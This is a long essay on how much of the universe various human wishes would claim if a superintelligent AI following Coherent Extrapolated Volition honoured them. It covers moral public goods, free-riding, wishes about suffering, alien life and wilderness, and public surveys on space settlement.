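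The estimate of billionaires' giving is indirect. According to the notes to *Convergence and Compromise*, people with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they give in proportion, they account for $40 billion to $50 billion. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and that giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. More recent figures from Altrata for the wider group are broadly consistent with this, with the ultra-wealthy spending $290 billion a year on luxury goods and giving $207 billion to philanthropic causes.

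Averages also hide large differences. In April 2026, Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* reported *Forbes* magazine's calculation that the five richest people in the world had given away 0.9 per cent of their net worth. The magazine's editor contrasted this with the 2 per cent of income that the average American gives, although shares of wealth and income are not directly comparable. *Forbes* also calculated what past donations would be worth if the donors had kept the money. By that measure, Bill Gates has given away $356 billion and still has $108 billion, and Warren Buffett has given away $214 billion and still has $149 billion.

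MacAskill and Moorhouse say that this evidence "weakly suggests" that much greater wealth would not greatly raise the share people spend on altruism. Even that may be too strong, because money that a billionaire reinvests this year may go to charity later, and Buffett has pledged 99 per cent of what he has left. Billionaires are also unlikely to be typical, since many people who would be content with $10 million presumably stop trying to get richer long before they reach a billion. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that people automatically turn to altruism once they have every ordinary comfort. Future technology might make that even less likely by giving rich people many more ways to spend money on themselves.

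### A model of private and shared wants

Selfish linear wants don't always win, even among people who care far more about themselves than about anything else. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why with moral public goods, which many people want to exist for moral reasons whether or not they benefit from them. Poverty relief is a familiar example. The economist Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that someone distressed by poverty gains just as much when somebody else pays to relieve it. Many people might therefore be willing to contribute only if everyone else did too.

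Forethought's model has three kinds of good. Basic goods, such as food, shelter and luxuries, are worth less and less to a person as they accumulate. Copies of oneself, in the form of computer simulations, have linear value, but only to the person copied. Everyone also places a linear value on a shared good, which might be new civilisations of flourishing people. If a person has *x* dollars' worth of basic goods and *y* dollars' worth of copies, and the world as a whole has *g* dollars' worth of the shared good, that person's utility is

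*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10^-12)*g*

In a world of ten billion people and $100 trillion, an extra dollar of basic goods adds 1/(2√*x*) to a person's utility, which falls as their spending on basic goods, *x*, rises. A dollar spent on copies adds 0.025, and a dollar spent on the shared good adds 5 × 10^-12. Each person therefore values a dollar spent on their own copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

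Suppose first that one ruler owns everything. The ruler buys basic goods until another dollar spent on them would add no more utility than a dollar spent on copies of the ruler. This happens when 1/(2√*x*) = 0.025, so √*x* = 20 and *x* = $400. All the remaining money goes to copies. The shared good gets nothing, because a dollar spent on it always adds less utility than a dollar spent on copies.

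If the money is instead divided equally, each of the ten billion people has $10,000 and decides alone how to spend it. Each person faces the same choice as the ruler, so they stop buying basic goods at $400 and spend the other $9,600 on copies. In total, $4 trillion goes to basic goods, $96 trillion to copies and nothing to the shared good.

Finally, suppose people can make a binding agreement under which everyone spends the same amount on the shared good. Each dollar a person contributes then comes with a dollar from every other person, so it buys $10 billion of the shared good. This is worth 10^10 × 5 × 10^-12 = 0.05 to each person, which is twice the value of a dollar spent on copies, so nobody buys copies. People stop buying basic goods when 1/(2√*x*) = 0.05, so √*x* = 10 and *x* = $100. The other $9,900 goes to the shared good.

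| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement makes everyone better off by their own standards. It raises each person's utility from 260 (20 from basic goods and 240 from copies) to 505 (10 from basic goods and 495 from the shared good).

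### How a weak wish can claim nearly everything

The strength of a linear want determines when people start spending on it, but has much less effect on how much they eventually spend. If the ruler cared a thousand times less about copies, the figure of 0.025 would become 0.000025. The ruler would then buy $400 million of basic goods, instead of $400, before making the first copy. But a ruler with $100 trillion would still spend more than 99.999 per cent of it on copies.

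The same reasoning applies to galaxies. Suppose a person would use the whole Milky Way for ordinary wants before giving a single star to any linear want. If that person decided how to use all 20 billion reachable galaxies, all but one would still go to the linear want.

In the third case, the shared good gets 99 per cent of the money because so many people care about it slightly. Each person values a dollar spent on copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good, so people would fund the shared good only if more than five billion of them took part. With four billion people instead of ten billion, a dollar under the agreement would be worth only 0.02 to each person, less than the 0.025 from copies, and everyone would go back to buying copies. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible,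 so smaller groups might be enough.

An AI that followed CEV might produce something like the third outcome, because it would look for what people's idealised wishes agree on. Nobody in the model wants anyone else's copies, but everybody would rather all contributed to the shared good than nobody did. The moral loss would depend on what the shared good is. If it were the moral optimum, the only loss would be the resources that went to basic goods. If it were only half as valuable as the moral optimum, nearly half of all achievable value would be lost for the sake of a wish that each person hardly cared about.

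### The problem of free-riding

The agreement in the third case would be hard to keep without enforcement. Suppose everyone else contributes and one person secretly spends the full $10,000 on basic goods and copies. That person gets 260 from private goods and still almost exactly 495 from the shared good, for a total of about 755 instead of 505. Everyone has the same incentive, and if everyone acts on it, no one funds the shared good.

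Forethought considered whether voluntary contracts could solve this problem, such as an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everybody to sign, a single refusal defeats it, but if it requires only 90 per cent, each person is tempted to let the others pay. In one of Forethought's examples, 1,000 people each value a dollar of the shared good 1 per cent as much as a dollar of their own copies. In equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

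With 100 million people who each value the shared good 0.1 per cent as much as they value their copies, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it 0.001 per cent as much, the chance of success falls to 0.001 per cent, even though success would bring each person $900 of benefit for every dollar paid. A person who foresaw such a contract might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that they would be left out of the deal while others paid. For these reasons, Forethought currently favours governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for.

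Forethought also describes evidential cooperation in large worlds, a way cooperation might arise without enforcement. It relies on the idea that a very large universe, or many universes, may contain huge numbers of minds that make decisions in similar ways. If so, a person who chooses the shared good has evidence that many of these minds are choosing it too. By this reasoning, even a single ruler might fund the shared good. But the ruler would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that the other minds exist and value the same thing.

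Free-riding would be less of a problem for an AI that already controlled the resources, because it would not need anyone to contribute. If people owned galaxies separately, though, the second outcome in the table would be more likely than the third, and most of the universe would then go toward private wants.

### Fixed shares and thresholds

The results also depend on whether people spend more on a cause when their money achieves more. Forethought points out that people today often seem to spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes, however much good it would do. Donors who learn that some charities do far more good than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. If people kept to fixed shares, an agreement that made the shared good ten billion times cheaper for each person would not lead anyone to spend more on it.

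Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests, as one explanation, that a person may behave like two negotiators, one who cares only about private goods and one who cares only about shared goods. If both kinds of good have diminishing returns of the same general form, the negotiators divide the person's wealth in the same proportions however rich the person is. If the value of private goods rises logarithmically and the value of shared goods rises linearly, the share spent on shared goods grows as the person gets richer.

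Dividing resources among wants in fixed shares would stop any single want from taking everything, but it would not keep people's total claims small. A person who devoted 2 per cent of everything to moral causes would, if given 20 billion galaxies, use 400 million for those causes and 19.6 billion for private purposes. However, the way people divide their resources doesn't show how much they would mind having less. Someone who always kept to the same shares might be almost as happy with one galaxy as with a billion.

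The small-cost argument would be stronger if private wants stopped at some threshold. Forethought gives an example in which each person wants only one unit of private goods and has a weak linear desire for the shared good. A single ruler would take one unit and spend the rest on the shared good. If ten billion people shared power instead, and even their combined interest in the shared good were too weak to outweigh a private unit, they would take ten billion units first, leaving less for the shared good.

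How much this matters depends on the size of the threshold. If it were one star each, ten billion people would take at most one star in a hundred billion, using Ord's lowest estimate of 10^21 reachable stars. If it were one galaxy each, they would take half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Even with the smaller threshold, nearly everything left would go to the shared good, because people's wish for it is linear.

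### When only some people have linear wants

Most people's wants might stop at a threshold, as the surveys about money suggest, while a minority's do not. Humanity's total claim could still be large. If three-quarters of people were content with a star each and the rest wanted as much as possible, the majority would leave almost the whole universe for the others to claim.

Trade could have the same effect. Suppose a person can have either one star near Earth or a 1 per cent chance of a thousand distant stars, which aliens may already have settled. Someone who wants only one star will choose the nearby one, while someone with linear wants will prefer the gamble, because it yields ten stars on average. Forethought expects people with diminishing wants to trade away most of their distant resources, so that people with linear wants would end up controlling most of the universe. Patience might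 help them too, since people who care as much about the far future as about the present tend to save more. But neither trade nor saving would have time to work if people made the main decisions early and could not reverse them.

Forethought notes that there are philosophical arguments for linear wants, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might make such wants much more common. Great wealth might do the same. But they don't assume that most people with linear wants will be altruists. They guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, about one in ten of those with linear wants would be.

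CEV might not give such a minority what it wants. An AI that acts only where people's idealised wishes agree would have no reason to build a billion copies of one person if everybody else objected, whereas a private owner could keep as many galaxies as the law allowed. But other people might not object if they didn't care about distant galaxies, and the minority's claim would then depend on whether the AI treated indifference as consent.

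### When smaller groups cooperate

People may also prefer to cooperate with those who are most like them. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist assigns a value of 1 to a unit of resources spent on personal copies, 0.01 to a unit spent on the nation and 0.0001 to a unit spent on what all humanity values. One billion of the example's ten billion people are nationalists of the same nation. If each of them contributes one unit to the nation, the result is worth 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million, to each nationalist. If all ten billion people contribute to the universal good instead, the result is worth 10 billion × 0.0001, or 1 million, so the nationalist prefers to cooperate with the smaller group.

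CEV's requirement of agreement would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the world had ten such nations, each with a billion people who felt the same way about their own country. Everyone would prefer, by a factor of ten, dividing the resources among the nations to pooling them for the universal good. An AI looking for agreement might then find that people agreed to divide the universe among nations, with each nation wanting as large a share as possible.

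Even something that everyone values may not be morally valuable. Forethought mentions that people might cooperate to punish wrongdoers too harshly, or to leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which it assumes would have no value. People might also agree to fill the galaxies with happy people much like themselves when other kinds of mind could get far more joy or freedom from the same resources. Forethought suggests that if people can cooperate and everyone cares at least a little about their shared goals, what those goals are may matter more than how selfish people are.

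## What would wishes about other minds and about expansion itself require?

People's shared goals may be about other minds anywhere in the universe, or about whether anyone should settle it. Such wishes apply to every reachable galaxy, so how much must be given up to satisfy them depends on how strict they are, which depends on which use of the universe is morally best.

Hedonium is one candidate. Another is a universe of varied flourishing lives, whose inhabitants are happy but also free, knowledgeable, attached to one another and different from one another. Most of them would presumably be digital, since far more digital lives than biological ones would fit. An AI that honoured a wish everywhere would give up roughly these shares of achievable value:

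| Wish | If hedonium is best | If varied flourishing lives are best |
|---|---|---|
| That nothing suffers | Almost nothing | Little, or nearly everything if good lives must include some suffering |
| That no digital mind is a slave | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| That alien life is left alone | The share of space kept for aliens | The same share, less whatever value the aliens' lives have |
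| That no place is filled with mindless bliss | Up to nearly everything | Nothing |
| That space stays untouched | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |
| That Earth life spreads | From a billionth to nearly everything | From a billionth to nearly everything |
| That people settle space | Very little | Nothing |
| That only human descendants settle it | Nearly everything | Nothing, or nearly everything if descendants must be biological |

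Several entries cover a wide range because people usually state these wishes without the details that decide the cost.

### That nothing suffers

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) distinguishes four causes of suffering: sadism, bad ideology, natural events such as earthquakes, and the pursuit of some other goal by the cheapest means. Factory farming is an example of the last, because people want meat and have no particular wish for animals to suffer.

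Advanced technology could add new sources of suffering. Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, points out that a superintelligence might build sentient parts into its own software, because feelings help to control behaviour, as they did in animal evolution. It might also simulate human history or the evolution of other species in such detail that the simulated creatures suffered. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft could reach a lifeless planet and eventually evolve into animals. To honour the wish, the AI would have to inspect its own programs, restrict what people could simulate and sterilise every spacecraft.

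The AI could not do this from Earth. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together only if a one-way message takes no more than about three months. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take at least 4.2 years. The AI would therefore have to send a copy of itself with every expedition. Each copy would need very little of a star's energy, but it would have to keep the same aims for billions of years without supervision.

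If hedonium is best, the only loss comes from this enforcement, but the loss could be much larger if varied flourishing lives are best. Gottlieb thinks any being capable of faring well or badly is likely to suffer at least a little. If he is right, a literal ban on suffering would exclude almost all of these lives. A ban on extreme and involuntary suffering would exclude far fewer, since it would allow sore muscles, disappointment and perhaps grief.

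Gottlieb describes a thought experiment that shows how strongly a person holds the wish. Suppose you could create a utopia where 100 inhabitants suffer extremely and nobody else suffers involuntarily. How many happy inhabitants would it need before you would create it? Someone who answers "a million" accepts one extreme sufferer for every 10,000 happy people, while someone who answers that no number is enough would rather create nobody.

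That second person might also object to a universe in which nobody suffers, if there was any chance that somebody would. Moret accepts that people can probably never rule out astronomical suffering while sentient beings exist and spread through space, since nobody can be certain which systems feel. An AI could guarantee that nothing ever suffered only by ensuring that nothing sentient existed. Fulfilling the wish that nothing suffers therefore means giving up little if people will accept a very small risk, but nearly everything if they will accept none, even when hedonium is the optimum.

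### That no digital mind is a slave

An AI would have little use for slaves under either optimum, because hedonium does no work and freedom is part of a flourishing life. The wish against slavery would require giving up much only if some essential work needed minds that could feel and that would refuse to do it if they were free. Nobody knows whether such work exists, and if it does, the AI could still design minds that enjoyed it.

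Some people would also call it slavery to design a mind to want only its assigned task, because that mind never had a chance to want anything else. The same is true of a digital mind built to feel nothing but euphoria. On this broader definition, hedonium might consist of slaves, and a wish against slavery would rule out nearly all of it. An AI would have to find out whether people object only to forcing a mind to act against its will, or also to choosing its will for it.

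Humanity might also not want to free digital minds. Arbital's discussion of CEV describes a "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90 per cent of people would accept, even after reflection, a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. The minority who objected would then have helped build a machine that did something they found horrific.

### Should other minds have a say?

Moret thinks animals and digital minds need more protection than human goodwill provides. He proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would do what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree they wanted if they could think for much longer in better circumstances. He argues mainly by analogy. If an AI extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose laboratory built it, those people might care about everyone else, but few of us would want to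 rely on that. Moret argues that animals and digital minds are in the same position when an AI extrapolates only human wishes.

He thinks their position is worse. People generally care less about animals than about other people, and they have inflicted enormous suffering on animals for the sake of taste. Digital minds may be easy to copy, so a single mistake could affect vast numbers of them. A population of wild animals can go on suffering without anyone maintaining it, whereas people would try to escape or rebel. It is also harder to tell whether a strange digital mind is suffering than whether a human is.

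The obvious reply is that human concern for other minds already counts. Arbital gives three versions of it:

- If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, an AI following CEV would give them one, and if people would not, including animals from the start might make a mistake permanent.
- Animals might have very strange extrapolated wishes, such as becoming god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
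- People disagree about animals, so it is fairer to let those who care use some of their influence to protect them than to settle the matter in advance.

Moret replies to the second point that the victims' wishes would count too. A great many creatures would want to avoid unbearable suffering, which he thinks is probably the strongest desire any creature can have. He rejects the third because it treats animals as something for humans to negotiate over, even though animals have their own interests at stake. The first does not settle whose wishes programmers should extrapolate. They have to choose before the AI can reflect on anyone's behalf, and choosing to start with humans alone is already a moral decision.

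Human concern might still be enough to protect animals in practice. Arbital notes that CEV need not work by majority vote, so a few people with strong feelings can outweigh many with weak ones. Once a superintelligence can provide anything people want to eat, few people would be likely to gain much from hurting animals, and a determined minority could stop the harm. Most people might not resist, just as the planner imagined by Bostrom and colleagues discourages factory farming once society is rich enough.

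Whether a minority could protect animals would depend on the bargaining rules. Arbital records Thomas Cederborg's objection to a rule that gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell, and the other 99 per cent value heaven at 1 and that hell at −100. To the 99 per cent, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather receive nothing than let the lottery go ahead, so the 1 per cent could demand the whole universe in exchange for not making a hell. Yudkowsky accepts this as sufficient reason not to use such a lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

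Moret also has to decide when the AI should start counting the wishes of future minds. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those. He proposes that the AI serve the beings that exist at each moment and add new ones once they appear. People might still choose to spread wild animals to other planets, but Moret expects the AI to stop the animals' suffering almost as soon as they could feel it.

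The proposal would change how much of the universe humans could claim. Wild animals already greatly outnumber people, and digital minds could one day outnumber both. If their wishes counted as much as ours, the wish that nothing suffers would have overwhelming support, but a wish held only by humans, such as keeping the Milky Way, might have very little. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after extrapolation.

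He also doubts whether anyone should try to carry out his plan. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. An error that reversed its goal would be far worse than a similar error in an AI that cared only about people. If powerful people strongly preferred ordinary CEV, a campaign for the alternative might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

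### That alien life is left alone, or helped

Baum and Owe suggest setting aside "exopreserves" around any inhabited worlds and optimising the space between them. They compare the result to Swiss cheese, with Earth's preserve as one of the holes. How much the AI would give up depends on how common life is and how large the preserves are. If one star in a million had life and the AI left only those stars alone, it would give up at most a millionth of the universe. If every inhabited world kept its whole galaxy, and most galaxies contained at least one such world, it would have to give up most of the universe.

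Some people would want the AI to help the aliens. Gottlieb argues that only conscious beings can be better or worse off, so alien microbes would probably need no help, although scientists might have reasons to protect them. But if alien animals lived like wild animals on Earth, many would starve, fall ill or be eaten, and an AI that left them alone would allow suffering it could prevent. Helping them would require changing the ecosystem that other people wanted the AI to respect.

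An intelligent species could at least tell the AI what it wanted, but it might want the surrounding galaxies for its descendants. Leaving it alone could then mean leaving it room to expand, which would take far more space than a preserve around its home.

### That no place is filled with mindless bliss

People who dislike the idea of hedonium object to what it is, so moving it further away would not satisfy them. In *Greening the Universe*, Andrea Owe, Baum's co-author, writes that her intuitions about the best long-term future in space do not favour maximising "intelligence and pleasure only". She pictures a future built around something like Earth's living ecosphere.

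If hedonism is true, a universe-wide ban on hedonium would sacrifice about as much value as any wish could, but how much depends on why people object. Some may object because they imagine hedonium as matter with a pleasure signal running through it and no thoughts at all. The AI could meet that objection by making ecstatic minds that also think, remember and differ from one another. If such a mind needed twice as much computing power as simple hedonium for the same amount of pleasure, the ban would sacrifice half of the achievable value. At a hundred times the computing power, it would sacrifice 99 per cent. If people also wanted minds to have real achievements and friendships, the loss might be greater still.

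By contrast, if varied flourishing lives are best, the ban costs nothing, since this optimum has no room for hedonium in the first place.

### That space stays untouched

Baum and Owe call the case for leaving the universe in its natural state the "cosmic preservation argument". Its supporters point out that the processes at work in lifeless places also eventually produced life on Earth. Some add that it is parochial to judge other worlds by standards that developed on this one.

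Baum and Owe cite the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston as a source of this argument, but his own position is more selective. In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, Rolston (1986) writes that humans ought to preserve "projects of formed integrity", meaning things nature has shaped into distinctive wholes. Under his six rules for recognising them, people should respect places that deserve a proper name, exotic extremes, places with a rich history, places where nature is still active, beautiful places, and places that transform how people see the world. He thinks every rock has some value, but too little to affect a decision. His principle permits exploration and even exploitation of space. For example, he would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the Moon's Mare Imbrium, a lava plain, but not in the crater Tycho.

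The philosopher Tony Milligan gives further reasons to protect lifeless places. In *Scratching the Surface*, on mining the Moon, he appeals to the Moon's cultural importance, the role that valued places have in human life, and a "last-man argument". In the usual form of that argument, the last person alive destroys something for no reason. If this seems wrong, the thing's value cannot depend on anyone being left to enjoy it. Milligan accepts that such reasons have limits. His *Valuing Humans and Valuing Places* (2018) bases the integrity of a place on how people actually value it and sets aside the question of inherent value. That would be enough for an AI following human wishes, but people mostly value places they know. The draft Declaration of the Rights of the Moon, written, Eos reports, by a group of mainly Australian academics, covers one familiar object and asserts its right to continue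 "unaltered, unharmed and unpolluted by human beings".

Persson distinguishes two reasons for valuing an uninhabited Mars. If Mars has value despite being lifeless, a settlement that left most of the landscape intact might do little harm. But if it has value because it is lifeless, a patch of lichen could ruin that value.

Baum and Owe reply that living planets are worth far more than dead ones. They argue that since turning Earth into a dead planet would clearly be bad, turning dead planets into Earths, or into something even better, should be good. They add that if people value space for its beauty, a sufficiently powerful technology might make its landscapes more beautiful.

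This is a strong objection to preserving every dead world, but it is weaker against Rolston, who agrees that people may value Mars less than Earth. A living planet can be worth more than a dead one even if converting the last dead planet in a galaxy would be a loss. Preserving only a sample of each kind would not fully meet Rolston's concern, because he says he wants to respect particular places and not just types of landscape.

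Leaving everything untouched would lose nearly all the value of either optimum, except to people who don't see it as a loss when possible people are never born. Gottlieb describes, but finds implausible, a strict "person-affecting" view on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On this view, failing to create happy people is not a loss, and an empty universe would be a loss only to those who wanted to use it.

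Protecting planets while using their stars would sacrifice far fewer resources. The Sun's planets together intercept less than one part in 100 million of its light. An AI could surround a star with solar collectors, leave gaps for the light that reaches the planets, and use almost all of the energy for whatever was morally best. The material for the collectors could perhaps come from asteroids that Rolston would not think worth naming. The planets themselves would look much the same, but the sky seen from them would be very different.

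### Using one eighth

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and Milligan argue that people should develop no more than one eighth of the Solar System and set the rest aside. They think this limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated reserves of iron ore.

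The fraction comes from the arithmetic of exponential growth. Once people have used an eighth of a resource, three more doublings will use all of it. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes about 20 years, so they would have about 60 years left. Elvis and Milligan want a limit that takes effect while there is still time to change course. The rule covers materials that people could exploit, and "wilderness" here means little more than places they have not developed.

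Elvis and Milligan apply the rule only to the Solar System, so it would restrict almost none of the reachable universe. By Ord's lowest estimate, the Sun is one of 10^21 reachable stars. If an AI extended the rule to the reachable universe, it could develop 2.5 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies and would have to leave the other 17.5 billion alone. If value is proportional to resources, that would lose 87.5 per cent of the value under either optimum.

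The reason for choosing an eighth would not apply to the reachable universe. Ships cannot travel faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and the expansion of space slows that growth further. The nearest eighth of the reachable universe is a sphere with half its radius. Even at the speed of light, ships would take more than ten billion years to reach the edge of that sphere, and they would never quite reach the edge of the whole. A civilisation that had used an eighth would therefore not exhaust the rest in three quick doublings. A person who wanted seven-eighths of the universe left wild would need another reason, such as Rolston's.

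The limit is also flexible. According to Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, if settlers on Mars eventually needed more than an eighth of the planet, people might protect a larger share of the asteroid belt in return. An AI could make similar exchanges between galaxies. If the total stayed the same, these exchanges would improve the choice of places, but the wish would still require nearly as many resources.

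### That life spreads

Some people would like a living universe, whether or not humans inhabit it. The chemist Michael Mautner (2005), in *Seeding the Universe with Life*, proposes using solar sails to send microbes to young stars. He reports experiments suggesting that the microbes could grow where they land, and he hopes that some will eventually evolve into intelligent beings who spread life further.

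The moral basis is what Mautner calls panbiotic ethics, the principle that people should always seek to expand life. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, he derives this principle from the biological unity of all living things. He argues that because humans belong to life, their purpose is to safeguard and propagate it. A critic could reply that people's biological origins don't determine what they ought to do. But people can want life to spread without accepting Mautner's argument, and an AI following CEV would respond to that desire.

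How much is lost depends on how much life would satisfy them. If they want life on every suitable planet, the AI could seed those planets and use the rest of each star's energy for something else. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so the loss might be around one part in a billion. But if people always want more life, as panbiotic ethics suggests, the AI would have to turn asteroids, moons and eventually everything else it could reach into habitats. Mautner values the genes and proteins that all known organisms share, so digital minds would not be a substitute. A universe full of these habitats would have little value by the standards of either optimum, because most of its inhabitants could be microbes, which Gottlieb thinks have no welfare.

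Mautner (2009) also asks whether people should spread all life or only intelligent life. The answer matters a good deal if varied flourishing lives are best. Intelligent organisms could flourish, whereas microbes might take billions of years to evolve into anything that could. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, weighs the enormous happiness that seeded worlds might eventually contain against the astronomical suffering. Evolution would determine the balance unless the AI intervened.

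### That people, or only their descendants, settle space

Many arguments for settling space call for only a few settlements. Gottlieb sets out one based on survival. A catastrophe could wipe out humanity only if it reached every group of people, so humanity would be safer if some groups lived far enough apart. Each extra settlement adds some protection, but after the first few thousand there can be little danger left. If people settled space for this reason, a small part of the Milky Way would be enough, and the cost would be negligible.

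Someone who wanted as many human descendants as possible would need much more. If digital people counted as descendants and varied flourishing lives were best, the AI could satisfy this wish without losing any value, because the lives in the optimum could be those of digital descendants. If hedonium were best, the AI would have to replace nearly all of it with descendants. If descendants had to be biological, satisfying the wish would lose nearly all the value of either optimum.

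To fulfill the wish that *only* human descendants settle space, the AI would also have to keep everyone else out. It would have to prevent people from creating unrelated digital minds, and perhaps prevent aliens from expanding. Some who hold this wish may care mainly about having many descendants, and an empty universe would disappoint them. Others may care more about keeping strangers away, which an empty universe would fully achieve.

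### Wishes that exclude one another

A planet cannot be both untouched and settled, or both lifeless and full of life. An AI could put settlements in one galaxy and leave the next one wild, which would partly satisfy people who value each additional wild galaxy. But someone who wanted no galaxy settled would still object, and someone who wanted no suffering anywhere would object if the AI allowed it in even one galaxy.

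The wish to spread life is hard to combine with the wish that nothing suffer. Moret expects suffering to dominate the lives of many animals that evolve on seeded planets. The AI could seed only organisms without nervous systems and remove any that began to develop them, but this would prevent the evolution of intelligence, which Mautner hopes for. It could instead watch over each ecosystem and relieve pain as it arose. That might satisfy Mautner, but not people who want nature to take its own course.

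The same conflict could arise even on a preserved Earth. In *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, an online discussion, one participant asks how confident anyone can be that no living person's extrapolated wishes would favour keeping parts of Earth's environment in their "natural" state. If even a few people held that wish strongly, and others felt just as strongly about wild animals' suffering, a larger preserve would not help, because they would disagree about what should happen in the same forest.

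## What do people say they want for humanity's future in space?

How often such conflicts would arise depends on what people want. Researchers have asked the public whether humanity should settle space, how large its population should be, and how much suffering a world could contain and still be worthwhile. People might change their answers on reflection, but any extrapolation of their wishes has to start from what they want now.

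### Whether humanity should settle space

A researcher gathering material for a book by MacAskill asked about settlement most directly. In an online survey, 403 college-educated Americans rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the hope that humanity will one day spread to other solar systems. The average was 4.71, a little above the neutral answer of 4.

Of the 75 people who were strongly in favour and gave reasons, 35 found the idea amazing or spoke of discovery and human potential, 28 thought humanity needed it to survive, and 14 wanted more room or resources. Three hoped to find intelligent life. Only one mentioned that more people would get to exist. Of the 24 people strongly against, 11 said that settlement was unlikely or impossible, which is a forecast rather than a wish. Eight thought humans would be a disaster for other solar systems, and two objected to colonisation.

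Most of the supporters' reasons would justify settling far less than the whole universe. A few thousand settlements would be enough for survival. The need for room depends on how many people there are. Curiosity could justify going further, since every galaxy would contain something new, but probes can explore a galaxy without anyone settling it. Creating more happy people is different, because each extra galaxy would make room for as many of them as the last.

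Only one supporter gave that reason, even though everyone in the survey had just read an argument for it. Before answering the questions, participants read two texts. One argued that people should create as many good lives as they can without making existing people worse off, and that this makes spreading through the galaxy a moral imperative. The other argued that future generations matter as much as the present one. These texts may well have raised the average, and people tend to agree with hopeful statements anyway. Participants may also have written down only the first reason that came to mind. Still, if people who had just read the argument did not repeat it, it is probably not a common motive among those who have never read it.

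Opinion polls usually ask about places closer to Earth. The Independent's *Most Americans favor US returning to moon and going to Mars* (2025) reported a YouGov and CBS News poll in which 67 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to send astronauts back to the Moon and 65 per cent wanted it to send them to Mars. Universe Today's *How the American Public Really Feels About the Booming Space Economy* (2026) described a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American voters that also found broad support for space exploration.

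Support for sending astronauts to the Moon or Mars looks much weaker when people rate it alongside other goals. For Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of Space* (2023), a random sample of 10,329 American adults rated priorities for NASA. Sixty per cent gave top priority to watching for asteroids that might hit Earth, but only 12 per cent did so for sending astronauts to the Moon and 11 per cent for sending them to Mars. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that, for each mission, another 45 per cent considered it important but less urgent, and that the share giving Mars top priority had fallen from 18 per cent in 2018.

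Many Americans seem to like the idea of human missions but not to want to give up much for them. This is weak evidence of how much of the universe they would claim, since a superintelligence could both send people to Mars and watch for asteroids.

Other poll questions measure people's predictions or their wishes for their own lives, rather than their wishes for humanity. About a third of Pew's respondents expected people to build long-term colonies on other planets by 2073, but someone can want such colonies and doubt that anyone will build them. YouGov asked 1,312 American adults whether they would want to spend the rest of their lives in a colony on Mars if they could get there safely. According to the *Go to Mars Crosstabs*, 25 per cent said yes and 62 per cent said no. YouGov (2021) found that 45 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 would go, while 80 per cent of those aged 55 and over would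 stay on Earth. But someone who would hate to leave Earth might still want others to settle the galaxy.

In *Superintelligence survey* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark came closer to the scale of the universe by asking "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" He published the answers of the first 14,866 people to respond, but they had chosen to take part. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), the institute, which Tegmark leads and which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, posted the survey on its website to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. The respondents probably think about the far future more than most people do, so even a lopsided result would be poor evidence about humanity as a whole. The question also doesn't specify what kind of life, so someone who wanted to seed planets with microbes could answer yes, and so could someone who wanted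 digital minds in every galaxy.

### The conditions people attach

Longer conversations show that people care about how humanity behaves in space as well as whether it goes. *Public Dialogue on Space* (Gisborne, Mackie and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops that the polling company Ipsos held for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Ninety-six people from Wrexham, Glasgow, Leicester and Cornwall spent two days discussing scenarios set in 2075.

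By the end, the participants were generally more worried about what humans might do to alien life than about what it might do to humans. Some recalled the diseases that Western explorers had carried to isolated tribes. The participants were certain that dividing territory would cause conflict. Some thought that no human could ever rightly own land in space, while others thought that countries and companies would not invest without ownership. Participants often suggested that an international body issue licences that it could later withdraw.

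Gisborne and colleagues warn that this kind of dialogue shows the range of people's views, not how many people hold them. It does show that some people other than philosophers wish to leave alien life alone. Some participants, though, found it much easier to justify taking resources from space, even living ones, when this would directly improve human health.

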